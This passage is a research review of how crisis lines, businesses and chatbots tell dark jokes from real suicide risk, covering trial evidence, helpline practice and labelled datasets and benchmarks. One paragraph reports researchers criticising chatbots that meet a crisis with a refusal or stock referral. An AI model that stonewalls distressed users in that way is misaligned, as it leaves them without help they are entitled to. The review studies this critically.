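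Dazzi and colleagues found 13 papers, published between 2001 and 2013, on whether asking people about suicide increases suicidal thoughts. None found a statistically significant increase. The most relevant of these for a business whose customers are mostly not in danger is a randomised trial in American high schools by Madelyn Gould and colleagues (2005). About 1,170 pupils completed a survey with questions about suicide, and a similar number completed one without them. Two days later the researchers asked both groups about suicidal thoughts, which 4.7% of the first group and 3.9% of the second reported. That difference could easily be due to chance, so the trial gives no sign of harm, but it was too small to rule out an increase of a percentage point or two.

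Several of the other papers tested more than a question. Some participants received telephone counselling or follow-up calls after a suicide attempt, and others took part in a school prevention programme, so their improvement may have come from that help. In a study of 63 women with borderline personality disorder and a history of suicide attempts, suicidality rose during 16.4% of assessment sessions and fell during 17.5%, so an average change close to zero can include sessions that go badly.

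Later reviews pooled results statistically:

- *On the Iatrogenic Risk of Assessing Suicidality* (2017) combined 13 articles and found no significant harmful effect.
- Blades, Stritzke and colleagues (2018), in *The benefits and risks of asking research participants about suicide*, combined 18 studies and found a small reduction in suicidal ideation, of 0.13 standard deviations. The odds of suicidal behaviour were about 29% lower.
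- Polihronis, Cloutier and colleagues combined eight studies that compared people who were asked with people who were not. They found no significant effect on suicidal behaviour, non-suicidal self-injury or distress, and called for more trials with a low risk of bias.

The evidence that asking about suicide does no harm on average is stronger than the evidence that it helps. Blades and colleagues also included exposure to other suicide-related content. Some of their results compare people before and after exposure, and people who join a study at a bad time often improve anyway.

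Hennefield and colleagues (2026) tested repeated questioning by sending 192 children online questions about suicidal thoughts, weekly if they had a history of such thoughts and monthly if they did not. Over 12 months, positive answers did not become more common with repeated asking, according to the National Elf Service's summary, *Asking preadolescents about suicide does not increase suicidal thoughts*. Adults who are already suicidal may react differently. In *Examination of Acceptability, Feasibility, and Iatrogenic Effects of Ecological Momentary Assessment*, Kivelä, Fiß and colleagues (2023) asked 82 people with current suicidal ideation to answer questions four times a day for three weeks. Average mood did not change, but 18% said afterwards that the questions had affected their suicidal thoughts, and people with more severe symptoms were more likely to report ill effects.

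Spangenberg, Spahn and colleagues interviewed 16 former psychiatric inpatients who had received similar prompts for months (*Qualitative content analysis of reactivity effects and feasibility of ecological momentary assessments*, 2026). Some said that a prompt had set off or intensified suicidal thoughts, but none said that one had led to a suicidal act. An assistant that asked the same question after every dark joke would resemble these studies more than the school trial.

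*Suicidal ideation and research ethics committees*, a letter replying to Dazzi and colleagues, objects that researchers can never rule out that a participant will decide on suicide after answering questions about it. That is true, but not asking also carries a risk, and the letter's argument gives no way to compare the two risks.

Unlike all these participants, a pizza customer has not agreed to take part in anything. Most participants were research volunteers or patients who knew that the subject might come up, and none of the reviews tested a question from a shop's chatbot. Asking about suicide can help software as well as people. In *Assessing the Need for Mental Health Support From Free-Text Responses*, a 2026 study, language models that scored people's written answers seemed to miss suicidality in particular, and did better once the researchers added an explicit question about it. Part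 of the gain came from how the models were judged, because they had to match ratings that psychotherapists made immediately after assessing self-harm and suicidality.

### How often helpers ask

The US national crisis line, 988 Lifeline, treats asking about suicide as a basic duty. The guide to its *Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy (2024)* puts a section headed "Ask About Suicide" before the one on assessing the level of risk.

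Brian Mishara and colleagues had observers listen silently to calls at 14 American crisis centres. *Comparing Models of Helper Behavior to Actual Practice in Telephone Crisis Intervention* (2007), which covers 2,611 calls, reports that the centres varied greatly in quality. *Establishing Standards for the Assessment of Suicide Risk Among Callers* (Joiner, Kalafat and colleagues, 2007) reports that in 1,431 monitored calls, helpers did not ask 723 callers, just over half, about suicide. Helpers knew that 159 callers were considering suicide and had decided how, but asked only 30 of them whether an attempt was already in progress. The centres belonged to a network reached through 1-800-SUICIDE, so helpers had little reason to think that asking about suicide was out of place.

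Joiner and colleagues describe a follow-up of 801 people whom crisis centres had classed as not suicidal. Fifty-two of them (6.5%) said they had been having suicidal thoughts when they called, and 27 of the 52 said they had told the worker. If they remembered correctly, in about half of these missed crises the worker heard about the suicidal thoughts and did not follow up. *An evaluation of crisis hotline outcomes. Part 1* reports suicidal thoughts in nearly 12% of the same group because it includes thoughts that began after the call.

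Studies that recruit only callers already known to be suicidal cannot detect hints that counsellors missed. Psychiatric News (2025) describes one such study, in which Gould and colleagues interviewed 437 callers about how the crisis line had treated them. Counsellors had identified all 437 as suicidal, so the study left out anyone whose hint they had missed.

Later studies also found uneven practice. In RAND's *Suicide Prevention Hotlines in California*, observers rated 241 calls at ten centres and found that compliance with guidelines on asking about suicide varied widely. The share of callers at risk also varied, from 3% at one centre to 57% at another. In *Depression stigma and management of suicidal callers*, a survey of German crisis-line counsellors, 26% said that they never asked specific questions about suicide risk, or asked only if the caller raised it. Their service did not require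 them to ask. Counsellors asked more readily if they felt well informed about suicide or attached less stigma to depression.

Training changes the tone of calls more reliably than it changes what counsellors ask. Gould, Cross and colleagues (2013) ran a randomised trial of ASIST at 17 American crisis centres, with observers monitoring calls. Callers who spoke to ASIST-trained counsellors seemed less depressed, less suicidal and more hopeful by the end, but these counsellors did not assess suicide risk more thoroughly than colleagues with the usual training. A chatbot could have an advantage because a developer can program it to ask about risk every time, though it still has to recognise which conversations call for the question.

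How human workers recognise that moment is partly a matter of habit. Hunt, Wilson and colleagues (2018), in *Patterns of Signs That Telephone Crisis Support Workers Associate with Suicide Risk*, had 137 Australian crisis-line workers rate how much risk each of 11 common warning signs indicated, once for male callers and once for female callers. A statistical technique then grouped the signs that workers tended to rate alike. Three patterns emerged:

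| Pattern | Signs for all callers | Extra signs for men | Extra signs for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | Intense anger, wish for revenge | Recklessness | None |
| Mood | Sleep problems, agitation, dramatic mood changes | None | Withdrawal, more alcohol or drugs |
| Hopelessness | Hopeless future, feeling trapped, no reason to live | None | None |

Hunt and colleagues know of no evidence that men and women who call helplines have different risk profiles, so they warn that workers may listen for the signs they expect and miss a caller who doesn't fit. Joking was not among the survey's 11 signs, and someone who makes light of dying may show none of the anger or agitation that workers listen for. The survey measured what workers believe and did not check whether callers with these signs were in more danger.

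A caller's yes to the direct question doesn't show how urgent the danger is. Joiner and colleagues stress that suicidal desire is common among distressed callers and, alone, is a weak indicator of immediate risk. Under their standards, helpers therefore also ask about capability (such as past attempts, access to means and intoxication), intent, and buffers such as social support and reasons for living.

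### Silent calls, pranks and tests

Children's helplines receive many calls in which the child says nothing, hangs up, swears or tells an absurd story while friends giggle nearby. Child Helpline International, the umbrella organisation for these services, counts such calls separately from counselling contacts. This keeps pranks out of the statistics on children's problems, but it does not mean that counsellors should hang up on these callers.

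Many helpline workers believe that some children make prank calls to test whether an adult answers, whether the adult gets angry and whether the line feels safe. These children may call back later with the real problem. The driver whom Pinker and colleagues describe similarly uses a hint to test the listener.

The belief that some children make prank calls before disclosing a real problem rests mainly on counsellors' experience. To test it, a helpline would have to connect a prank with a later disclosure by the same child, which is hard for a service that promises confidentiality and doesn't insist on names. It would also have to count the pranksters who never had anything to disclose. In *Who's the Friend in the Background?* (2007), Emmison and Danby studied how counsellors at Kids Help Line in Australia judge whether an individual call is authentic without that knowledge. Friends in the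 background are one clue that a call is a prank, but a frightened child might also want friends nearby.

A phone counsellor who humours a prank caller keeps another child waiting. A chatbot can answer thousands of people at once, so a civil reply to an apparent prank barely delays anyone else.

Text lines deal with a shortage of counsellors by reordering the queue. At Crisis Text Line, an American charity, software estimates risk from a person's first messages and moves those at highest estimated risk to the front. The charity has reported that some everyday words predicted a need for emergency services better than the word "suicide" did. Software can therefore learn to detect implicit risk, but these words came from people who had already chosen to text a crisis line, and the same words would mean very little in a grocery order.

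Suppose 20 people are waiting and a counsellor becomes free every three minutes. The last person would wait an hour. If the software moves them to the front, they wait three minutes and the other 19 each wait three minutes longer. A false alarm therefore causes only a short delay, and someone whose crisis the software misses still reaches a counsellor eventually. A business with human support staff could order its handoff queue in the same way. If an assistant has no staff behind it, a customer whose crisis it misses may never reach a person.

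### Staff with another job to do

Call-centre workers at banks, energy companies and debt collectors are a closer parallel to a narrow-purpose assistant than crisis counsellors are, because customers contact them about bills and their scripts are about bills. If a customer tells a debt collector to send the next letter to the cemetery, the remark could be sarcasm or a warning. The charity Money and Mental Health has reported that people in problem debt are about three times as likely as others to have thought about suicide in the past year, so a debt collector has more reason than a pizza shop to ask what the customer meant.

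In Britain, the Money Advice Trust, a debt charity, and researchers at the University of Bristol published guidance for debt collectors that includes the BLAKE protocol for customers who disclose suicidal thoughts:

- Breathe, to focus.
- Listen, to understand.
- Ask, to discover more about the situation and how immediate the danger is.
- Keep safe, by following the firm's procedure for getting help.
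- End with a summary of what has been agreed.

BLAKE is based on the idea that a call handler can do a limited job well without becoming a counsellor. The first step is for the handler's benefit, since a clerk who hears such a remark in the middle of a payment plan may panic or carry on with the script. Only the second is a risk for a chatbot. The protocol also relies on the firm deciding in advance whom staff should call, and an assistant needs the same preparation. BLAKE is less help with jokes because it starts after the handler has recognised a disclosure.

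Samaritans, the British and Irish helpline charity, supports asking directly about suicide, but its *Small Talk Saves Lives* campaign, run with the railway industry and British Transport Police, starts more gently. It encourages passengers to approach someone who looks distressed at a station with an ordinary remark, such as a comment on the weather, to interrupt the person's thoughts and give them a chance to talk. The pizza assistant might similarly say, "That sounded a bit like a goodbye. Are you OK?" This is easier to send than a question containing the word "suicide" when the person was probably joking, but it is also easier to brush off. If the answer was worrying, the assistant would need to ask directly about suicide.

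### Emergencies disguised as orders

In November 2019 a woman in Oregon, Ohio, called 911 and asked for a pizza because a man was attacking her mother and could hear the call. The dispatcher, Tim Teneyck, first told her she had the wrong number. When she insisted he did not understand, he realised what was happening and switched to questions she could answer while appearing to order, asking whether the man was still there and whether she needed medical help. He then told officers to turn off their sirens before they arrived. Police arrested a man at the address.

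Teneyck's training had not prepared him for the call, though he had seen the idea on social media. After the story spread, the National Emergency Number Association, an American professional body, warned people not to rely on secret phrases because other dispatchers might not recognise them.

A pizza order stood out on that call because people don't call 911 to buy food. At a pizza chain the same sentence would be ordinary and reveal nothing, so an assistant there has to notice what does not belong in an order. Restaurant staff did this in Florida in 2015, when Cheryl Treadway's boyfriend was holding her and her children hostage. She persuaded him to let her order through Pizza Hut's app, and asked for 911 in the comments field. Staff, who knew her as a regular customer, called the police. Her plea was explicit, but it could only work if somebody read the comments.

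In the spring of 2020, with families confined at home by the pandemic, a Polish teenager, Krystyna Paszko, created a Facebook page where victims of domestic abuse could ask for help in disguised messages. The page, *Rumianki i bratki* ("Chamomiles and Pansies"), appeared to sell natural cosmetics. When someone asked about a cream, a psychologist from the Centre for Women's Rights, a Polish charity, replied while posing as a sales assistant. The psychologist might ask how the customer's skin reacted to alcohol, for example, so that the victim could describe a partner's drinking without alarming anyone who looked at the screen. Placing an order and giving an address meant that the victim wanted the police to come. About 350 people had used the page by early 2021.

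The questions kept up the pretence, as Teneyck did on his call. This is an important exception to asking directly, because a plain question about violence could put the customer in more danger if an abuser may be reading the chat. A question that allows an innocent answer is safer, but a real shop's assistant would have to invent one without a code agreed in advance, and nearly all of its customers would simply want face cream.

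Britain has a procedure for 999 callers who cannot speak. If a mobile caller stays silent, the operator asks them to cough or tap the handset, and then the caller hears a recorded instruction to press 55 to reach the police. Pressing two keys is about as simple as a reply to a check-in question can be, but a caller who doesn't press them may still be in danger. In 2013 Kerry Power made a silent 999 call from her home in Plymouth and did not press 55. Her call was not put through to the police, and her former partner killed her.

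### What a person on the line can do

A crisis worker on the phone can hear hesitation, crying, slurred speech or another person in the room. Hunt and colleagues note that their written survey could not capture how callers and workers influence each other as they speak. Voice can also mislead, as it did the friend who heard a suicide threat delivered with a smile. Text-line counsellors work without vocal cues, so lacking them does not make the job impossible for a chatbot.

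Crisis workers also have colleagues. In *The impact of their role on telephone crisis support workers' psychological wellbeing*, an Australian survey, workers reported an average of two other crisis workers and nearly three additional staff at their centre during a shift. Thirty per cent had spoken to their designated support worker during their latest shift. Workers took about seven calls and spent 115 minutes talking, or roughly 17 minutes per call. That gives a conversation that starts as a joke more time to turn into something else than a pizza order, which may be over in a minute.

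*Helping Callers to the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline* (2016) explains that the line's policies favour collaboration with callers, but require helpers to send emergency services without consent when nothing less invasive will preserve the caller's life. Most chatbots cannot send emergency services, and a mistaken police visit can cause serious harm. The pizza assistant does have the customer's address, which an anonymous helpline often lacks. A person should decide whether the assistant ever passes it on, but there may be nobody at the company to make that decision at midnight.

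A helper can also stay on the line after giving the caller another number. A chatbot could keep the conversation open in the same way, although some drop the subject once they have given a crisis resource.

### The case for copying community helpers

Kaveladze, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *From Risk Avoidance to User Empowerment in AI Mental Health Crisis Support*, argue that general chatbots should behave more like trained community helpers, such as teachers, religious leaders and peers. They object to chatbots that respond to a crisis with a refusal or a standard helpline referral. They attribute this design mainly to developers' fear of liability. Some users have no one else to talk to at that moment, and a teenager opening up for the first time may take a stock referral as a rejection.

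In their alternative, the chatbot would first ask directly about risk and respond in proportion to the answer. It would stay supportive before and during a referral, work with the user to find next steps that are realistic for them, and offer help such as making a safety plan or practising a crisis-line call. It would also discuss suicide openly and say that trained humans are more reliable.

The paper's declaration lists its authors' company ties. Seven of the 14 worked for Microsoft, which makes the Copilot chatbot, during at least part of the writing. Two work for LivingWorks, and another co-founded Navi, whose products the paper does not use or mention. The paper recommends legal protection for developers who follow its proposed design guidelines, which would benefit companies such as Microsoft, though these ties do not make its argument wrong.

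Kaveladze and colleagues quote the psychologist J. Snyder, who wrote in 1971 that the philosophy behind community helpers is against making formal referral standard procedure. But LivingWorks used the same quotation in 2013 to explain how ASIST differs from most community-helper training, which it said teaches people to identify, intervene and refer. QPR, for example, has "Refer" in its name. A chatbot that asks a direct question and then gives a helpline number would be following this more common training quite closely.

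The paper is a proposal and reports no trial of a chatbot built this way. It cites a survey in which most people who had used a chatbot during a mental-health crisis wanted as much help as possible and worried less about harm. That sample probably underrepresents people who tried a chatbot and disliked the idea of confiding in it. The paper acknowledges that a warm, humanlike chatbot could encourage vulnerable users to rely on it too much. The proposal covers only adults and older adolescents, and the paper says younger children need stricter safeguards.

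They also point out that if a chatbot has spent months playing a zany alien friend, a sudden change to an authoritative helper may jar, yet attempting a crisis intervention as an alien could be just as inappropriate. They leave the solution to design work with users, clinicians and people who have been through a crisis. A pizza assistant with a jokey brand voice would have a milder version of this problem, since it has no long friendship to disrupt and can drop the voice for one sentence to ask whether the customer is safe. Drawing up a safety plan involves much more, and staff who follow BLAKE are not expected to attempt it alone.

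## Labelled datasets: can the words alone separate a joke from danger?

A crisis worker can ask a caller what a remark meant, but a crisis check must decide from the words alone whether a remark warrants a question. To test how well software can do this, researchers use labelled datasets, collections of messages that people have sorted into categories such as "joke" and "suicidal". Results so far show that software can separate most plainly serious messages from most plainly flippant ones, but it struggles with messages that could be either, as do the people who label them.

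### How researchers build a labelled dataset

Researchers usually collect text by searching for keywords or by downloading posts from a forum on the subject. *Learning from various labeling strategies for suicide-related messages on social media* (2017) collected about 1.7 million tweets by searching Twitter for seven terms, including "suicide", "depression" and "seek help". The last-supper pizza order contains none of the seven terms, so the search would have missed it.

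They then write a label scheme, which lists the categories and gives rules for doubtful cases. These rules largely determine how jokes are labelled. *Detecting potentially harmful and protective suicide-related content on twitter* (2021) labels jokes, suspected sarcasm and flippant remarks as off-topic, along with any thought whose authenticity is really unclear. That may be sensible for a study of what the public reads about suicide, but a crisis check trained on those labels would learn to ignore the messages that call for a check-in question.

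Next, two or more annotators label the same messages independently, and the researchers measure how often they agree. Some agreement would occur even if everyone guessed, so many studies report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of messages on which the annotators agree and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. In one collection of suicide memes, two annotators chose the same severity level for 72% of the memes and kappa was 0.65, which implies that they would have agreed on about 20% by chance.

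Disagreement between annotators limits how accurate a classifier can be shown to be. Suppose two annotators each label nine messages in ten correctly and make their mistakes independently. If there are only two labels, they will agree on 82% of messages (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). A perfect classifier would match either annotator only 90% of the time, so it would appear to be wrong on a tenth of the messages.

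Adding readers raises this ceiling. A majority vote of three such readers would be right about 97% of the time, but only if their mistakes are independent. A farewell that sounds like a joke may fool all three, and they would then agree on the wrong label.

### Flippant tweets

Researchers used Twitter early on to study flippant mentions of suicide in bulk. In *Multi-class machine classification of suicide-related communication on Twitter*, Burnap, Colombo and colleagues (2017) listed 62 phrases that suggest suicidal intent, such as "don't want to exist" and "kill myself". Over six weeks in 2014, they collected more than four million tweets containing these phrases, and added tweets that named people whose suicides had been in the news. At least four crowd workers then classified each tweet in a sample of 1,000 using seven categories. Flippant references to suicide made up 30% of the final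 dataset, and possible suicidal intent made up 13%.

These figures partly supply the count of harmless jokes that studies of deaths cannot provide. Leaving aside news, campaigns and condolences, readers judged about three in ten of these tweets to be possibly serious, which is hundreds of times the 0.1% base rate used in the earlier examples. If the ratio were roughly similar in a shop's chat window, an assistant would have good reason to ask a customer who types "kill myself" what they mean, even though the customer is probably joking. But the ratio applies only to explicit phrases, so it doesn't show how many last-supper jokes are serious.

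The best classifier found 58 of the 78 tweets that showed possible suicidal intent, a sensitivity of 74%. It mistook 15 of the other 20 for flippancy and classed 11 of 177 flippant tweets as suicidal. Burnap and colleagues attribute the confusion mainly to people using the same language in both cases. They describe users writing "I want to kill myself" about a television programme they disliked, or because they could not find their favourite crisps.

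The classifier had an easier task than a deployed crisis check would have. The researchers kept only the 816 of 1,000 tweets on which at least three of four annotators agreed, so they never tested the classifier on the tweets that most divided human readers. When they later drew 2,000 tweets from a full year, at least three annotators agreed on only 1,121.

Some cues that worked on Twitter would mislead a narrow-purpose assistant. Burnap and colleagues gave their classifier words such as "work" and "school" as signs of flippancy, because people who mention suicide alongside them are often just complaining. But school comes up in nearly every conversation with a homework assistant, so the same cue would make those conversations seem more likely to be harmless, including one with a pupil who is desperate about an exam.

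Bridianne O'Dea and colleagues had used a simpler scheme in 2015, sorting tweets into "strongly concerning", "possibly concerning" and "safe to ignore". Burnap and colleagues report that O'Dea's classifier correctly identified 80% of the strongly concerning tweets. The middle category is useful for a business because it separates out doubtful messages, which would suit a check-in question. Wang, Wan and Paris (2016), in *The Role of Features and Context on Suicide Ideation Detection*, improved on O'Dea's results but found that language features from earlier mental-health research helped only marginally.

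### Casual wording as a sign of safety

Later researchers tried to teach models the difference between casual and serious wording directly. Ghosh, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Just a Scratch*, built a dataset called SHINES from 4,206 posts on Reddit's mental-health and self-harm forums and 1,000 posts generated with ChatGPT. Three annotators marked each post as self-harm or not, with an agreement (kappa) of 0.78. They also marked phrases within the posts as casual mentions or serious intent. In one casual mention, someone who had spilled coffee on a keyboard joked about electrocuting themselves next.

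The researchers also made a table of 100 emoji, rating each one's chance of appearing in casual and in serious contexts as low, medium or high. The coffin is rated low for casual contexts and high for serious ones. The face with tears of joy, probably the nearest emoji to "lol", is rated high for casual contexts but still medium for serious ones, because people often use it to mask pain. By these ratings, danger is less likely when a message contains a laughing emoji, but still possible.

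A small Llama model had an F1 score of 0.74 on SHINES without special training. F1 combines precision *P* and recall *R* as 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*), so both must be high for a high score. Training on the dataset raised the score to 0.83. Training that also covered the marked phrases raised it to 0.84, and adding the emoji table raised it to 0.88. One emoji appeared 706 times with casual mentions and twice with serious intent.

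The composition of SHINES makes these scores less impressive as evidence about jokes.

| | Posts | With a casual mention | With serious intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 2,499 | 34 | 2,488 |
| Not self-harm | 2,707 | 2,707 | 0 |

Every harmless post contains a casual mention, but only 34 self-harm posts do. A model could therefore get about 99% of the posts right by treating any casual mention as proof of safety. It would get those 34 wrong, and they resemble the cases bereaved friends described, in which people announced their suicide with a smile or joked about it in the pub. A business that trained its crisis check on such data would be teaching it to take joking as a sign of safety, as those friends did.

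A single post can also contain both casual and serious signals. Ghosh and colleagues give the example of a post about a rough day whose writer feels close to "losing it". One emoji in the post could imply self-harm, and another suggests irony. ChatGPT-4o classed the post as not self-harm, while Google's Gemini classed it as possible self-harm.

### Grading jokes as if their authors meant them

*FigSIM* (Chen, Carrotte and colleagues, 2026) labels how severe a joke's content is and, separately, whether it is figurative. Its 1,049 memes come from a Reddit forum devoted to suicide memes. The severity labels range from none to death, with a wish to be dead, ideation, planning and attempts in between, and most of them follow the Columbia scale. Other labels record metaphor, puns and irony. Only 146 of the memes have no figurative element.

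In one meme, a man labelled as the writer's mother slaps tape over a leaking tank. The leak stands for the writer admitting to being suicidal, and the caption accuses the writer of wanting attention. The annotators labelled the meme as a metaphor and as suicidal ideation, and marked the mother as a harmful factor because she stops the writer from seeking help. If they had used a scheme that put every joke in a harmless category, they would have recorded neither the suicidal ideation nor the mother's role, nor that the meme was a metaphor.

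Two annotators, one from psychology and one from computing, labelled each meme, and a third settled disagreements. Agreement (kappa) was 0.65 for severity, 0.56 for figurative language, and lowest for irony and sarcasm, at 0.52. The annotators often disagreed about whether a meme was ironic, even though they had practised together on trial batches.

FigSIM's annotators treated each meme as indirect self-expression unless it clearly indicated otherwise. Chen and colleagues stress that the labels give no diagnostic information about the people who made the memes, so a label of "suicide planning" means that the meme expresses planning, whether or not its maker has a plan. The dataset can therefore test whether a model can identify what a dark joke is about, but not whether it can detect that the person joking is in danger.

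The best models did moderately well at this narrower task. Gemini 3 Pro, after seeing six examples, scored 71.6% on severity, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 70.2% on figurative language. Both scores are macro-F1, which averages the F1 for each label so that rare labels count as much as common ones. The severity score is close to the 72% raw agreement between annotators. Although the two measures differ, their closeness suggests that much higher scores would be hard to interpret.

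Chen and colleagues also ran the memes through three commercial or openly available moderation tools, which flag content that may be harmful. The table gives the percentage of memes that each tool flagged for suicide or self-harm.

| Labelled severity | Azure AI Content Safety | Llama Guard 3 | OpenAI moderation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 30 | 14 |
| Wish to be dead | 27 | 31 | 24 |
| Ideation | 62 | 39 | 48 |
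| Planning | 56 | 51 | 50 |
| Attempts | 66 | 43 | 58 |
| Death | 63 | 33 | 50 |

Flag rates generally rise with severity, though not steadily. Azure's tool flagged memes expressing a wish to be dead slightly less often than memes with no suicidal severity, so its flags did not help distinguish the mildest level from none. All three tools missed at least a third of the memes about attempts. Developers build such tools mainly to protect people who see the content, so these rates do not measure how well the tools would work as crisis checks. But a business with no other safeguard cannot rely on a moderation tool to catch dark jokes.

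Azure's tool also rates the severity of self-harm content from 0 to 7, and among memes with the same human label, it tended to give figurative ones lower scores. In one comparison, Gemini similarly underrated the severity of 29 of 48 ironic memes and 3 of 7 others, though the sample is too small to show how large the effect is. Models underrated severity even when they had correctly recognised the figurative language, so recognising a joke is evidently not enough for a model to judge how serious its subject is.

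### Hints with no harmless messages beside them

Memes usually mention death openly. *Can Large Language Models Identify Implicit Suicidal Ideation?* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studies hints that do not, using DeepSuiMind, a dataset generated for the paper from two psychological theories. One underlies the Death/Suicide Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people link words about themselves with words about life or death. People with suicidal tendencies tend to link themselves with death more strongly. The other concerns automatic negative thoughts, such as treating one setback as proof that everything will always go wrong.

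The researchers turned these patterns into instructions for a language model in several steps:

1. They chose a situation, such as debt, bullying or grief.
2. They added two or three association patterns, such as feeling cut off from other people's enjoyment of life.
3. About half the time, they added one or two negative thinking habits.
4. They had a model suggest everyday details to stand for life and death, such as a warm coffee or a blank screen.
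5. They asked a model to combine everything into a casual first-person message that hinted at wanting to disappear without mentioning death.

In one of the resulting texts, the writer watches an excited child in a queue, describes feeling like a spectator in their own life, and imagines fading out like the end of a film.

The researchers kept a text only if two annotators both saw suicidal ideation in it, which left 1,308 texts. This check removes texts in which the model failed to convey suicidal ideation, but it also removes those that convey it too subtly for one of the annotators to notice. Because no real person wrote the texts, the label "suicidal" rests on the instruction to the model and the impressions of two annotators.

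Li and colleagues had eight models reply to the texts and used GPT-4 to grade the replies. The share of suitable replies ranged from 36% for Llama-3-70B to 86% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the share of harmful ones from about 1% to 20%. The paper concludes that most of the models struggled to detect implicit suicidal ideation. But the study didn't ask the models whether they had detected it, and a reply could fail just because it didn't encourage the person to seek outside support. All eight models are well behind current ones.

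In a second test, the researchers told the models that the person had been expressing existential concerns and instructed them to respond carefully. Harmful replies became less common for seven of the eight models, but suitable replies also became less common for six of them. The warning seems to have made the models more cautious without making them more helpful.

DeepSuiMind contains no harmless messages. Song, Escobar-Viera and colleagues (2025) inadvertently showed how much this matters in *Two-Stage Voting for Robust and Efficient Suicide Risk Detection on Social Media*. Using three sets of instructions, they asked GPT-5 to classify a larger version of DeepSuiMind, with 1,605 texts, and a set of Reddit posts, about half of them suicidal.

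| Instructions to GPT-5 | DeepSuiMind texts flagged | F1 on DeepSuiMind | F1 on Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act as a balanced expert | 52% | 68 | 85 |
| Be conservative | 56% | 72 | 88 |
| Be ultra-sensitive | 99% | 99.5 | 71 |

The ultra-sensitive instructions look almost perfect on DeepSuiMind, but a program that flagged every message would score 100 there. On a set evenly divided between risky and harmless messages, that program would score 67, not much less than the 71 that GPT-5 achieved on Reddit. The ultra-sensitive version's F1 and recall imply that it flagged about 82% of the harmless Reddit posts, and at that rate a pizza chain's assistant would offer a helpline to most of its customers.

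Song and colleagues report much better results for a system that combines several classifiers, with F1 scores of about 98 on Reddit and 99.7 on DeepSuiMind. But even the Reddit test doesn't show whether the system can tell jokes from danger, because its labels depend on where a person posted. The "suicidal" posts come from a support forum called SuicideWatch and the "non-suicidal" ones from a forum for teenagers. If a teenager disclosed real suicidal thoughts on the second forum, the post would be labelled non-suicidal.

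### Coded slang and divided practitioners

The 10,003 prompts in VEILED-SH come mostly from public posts in Singapore. Mental-health workers there told Tan and colleagues about young people's expressions that outsiders may not recognise, such as "sewer slide" for suicide, "barcode" for self-harm scars and "kms" for "kill myself". A crisis check could look for a list of such terms, but slang changes, and some of it has ordinary meanings, as when a customer asks a parcel-tracking assistant about a barcode.

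Tan and colleagues separate three things that other datasets combine in one label. Intent is what the message conveys, from benign to suicidal. Function is why someone might say it, for example to seek relief from a feeling, to make sense of life or to get another person to notice. Response is what a helper should do, such as ask a follow-up question, offer support, give advice or direct the person to other help. Two practitioners can therefore agree that a customer is distressed but disagree about whether to offer a helpline.

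Three peer-support workers and three clinicians labelled the same 30 cases. Tan and colleagues measured the overlap between each pair with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of labels both people chose by the number at least one of them chose. If two practitioners both pick distress, a wish to be noticed and support, but one adds a follow-up question and the other adds advice and a referral, they share three labels out of six and score 0.5. The average score was 0.507 among the peer-support workers and 0.545 among the clinicians.

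Agreement was high in both groups of practitioners on whether a message expressed suicidal intent, at 0.898 on a chance-corrected scale where 1 is perfect. Clinicians agreed much less on whether a message showed general distress (0.248), and peer-support workers hardly agreed at all on when to give advice (0.069). Agreement on when to ask a follow-up question was modest, at 0.392 among peer-support workers and 0.436 among clinicians, even though the practitioners who reviewed the scheme had stressed such questions.

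Six practitioners could not label all 10,003 prompts, so Tan and colleagues calibrated an automated labeller to each practitioner's 30 cases. One labeller classes 55% of the prompts as benign and another 27%. The share of prompts for which they recommend a follow-up question ranges from 32% to 84%. The labellers imitate the practitioners from very few examples, and the researchers warn that they preserve only part of the real disagreement. Still, two businesses that tuned their crisis checks to different practitioners could treat the same customer quite differently while both following expert advice.

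A chatbot's score also depends on the choice of expert. Tan and colleagues scored replies from five current systems on whether they were appropriate and included everything a given labeller recommended. The same replies from GPT 5.6 Terra passed 65% of the time by one peer-support standard and 91% by another. All five systems nearly always offered support when a labeller called for it, but they asked a recommended follow-up question only 60% to 83% of the time. A sympathetic reply without that question doesn't help the assistant find out whether the customer was joking.

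### One message in four conversations

Ghosh and colleagues give "I'm done with this", followed by a suitable emoji, as an example of a casual remark. The same words can mean something else in a different conversation. The situations below are invented, and the labels are plausible readings under Tan and colleagues' intent scheme.

| Where the person writes it | What has just happened | Plausible label |
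|---|---|---|
| Homework assistant | The pupil has answered the last algebra question | Benign |
| Parcel-tracking assistant | The assistant has announced a third delay | Benign, or mild distress |
| Debt-collection assistant | The customer has said they lost their job and cannot sleep | Distress, with a need to ask more |
| Mental-health screening form | The form has asked how the person feels about being alive | Suicidal, at least a passive wish to be dead |

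The four words alone don't distinguish the first row from the last. A classifier that receives only the latest message must give all four people the same label, and if most training examples resemble the first row, that label will be "benign". Sending the classifier the previous turns and a description of the assistant's job would supply most of the missing information at little cost to a business.

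Each prompt in VEILED-SH belongs to one of four settings: an opening message to a support chatbot, a forum post, a search query or an answer on a screening form. The forum posts keep their original wording apart from anonymisation, while language models rewrote other source texts to fit the remaining settings. Two of the researchers checked 270 rewrites and estimated that about 10% did not preserve the severity of the original. Rewriting a message for a new setting can therefore change how serious it seems, even when the rewrite is meant to keep the same meaning.

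Researchers have begun to simulate whole conversations, but the four recent datasets label each post, meme or prompt on its own, without reference to any earlier exchange with an assistant. This suits a forum better than a chat, where the meaning of a remark may depend entirely on the sentence before it.

### What labels leave out about the writers

A label records how a reader understood a message, and none of these datasets shows what later happened to the writer. Chen and colleagues removed usernames to protect privacy, Tan and colleagues did not try to identify or contact the people who wrote their source posts, and the texts in DeepSuiMind have no human author to follow.

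In one study that Burnap and colleagues cite, Twitter users in their early twenties answered questions about their own histories. Those who had tweeted phrases such as "want to commit suicide" were considerably more likely to have ever attempted suicide. The link was weaker for "want to die", perhaps because people say it flippantly after a bad day. Wording can therefore carry some information about the writer as well as about the reader's impression. But the study looked at past attempts and explicit phrases, so it cannot show what a veiled joke predicts.

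Someone who labels a transcript from its words alone can miss the danger behind a plain denial. Song and colleagues cite a study of patients who died by suicide, 78% of whom had denied suicidal thoughts in their final conversations.

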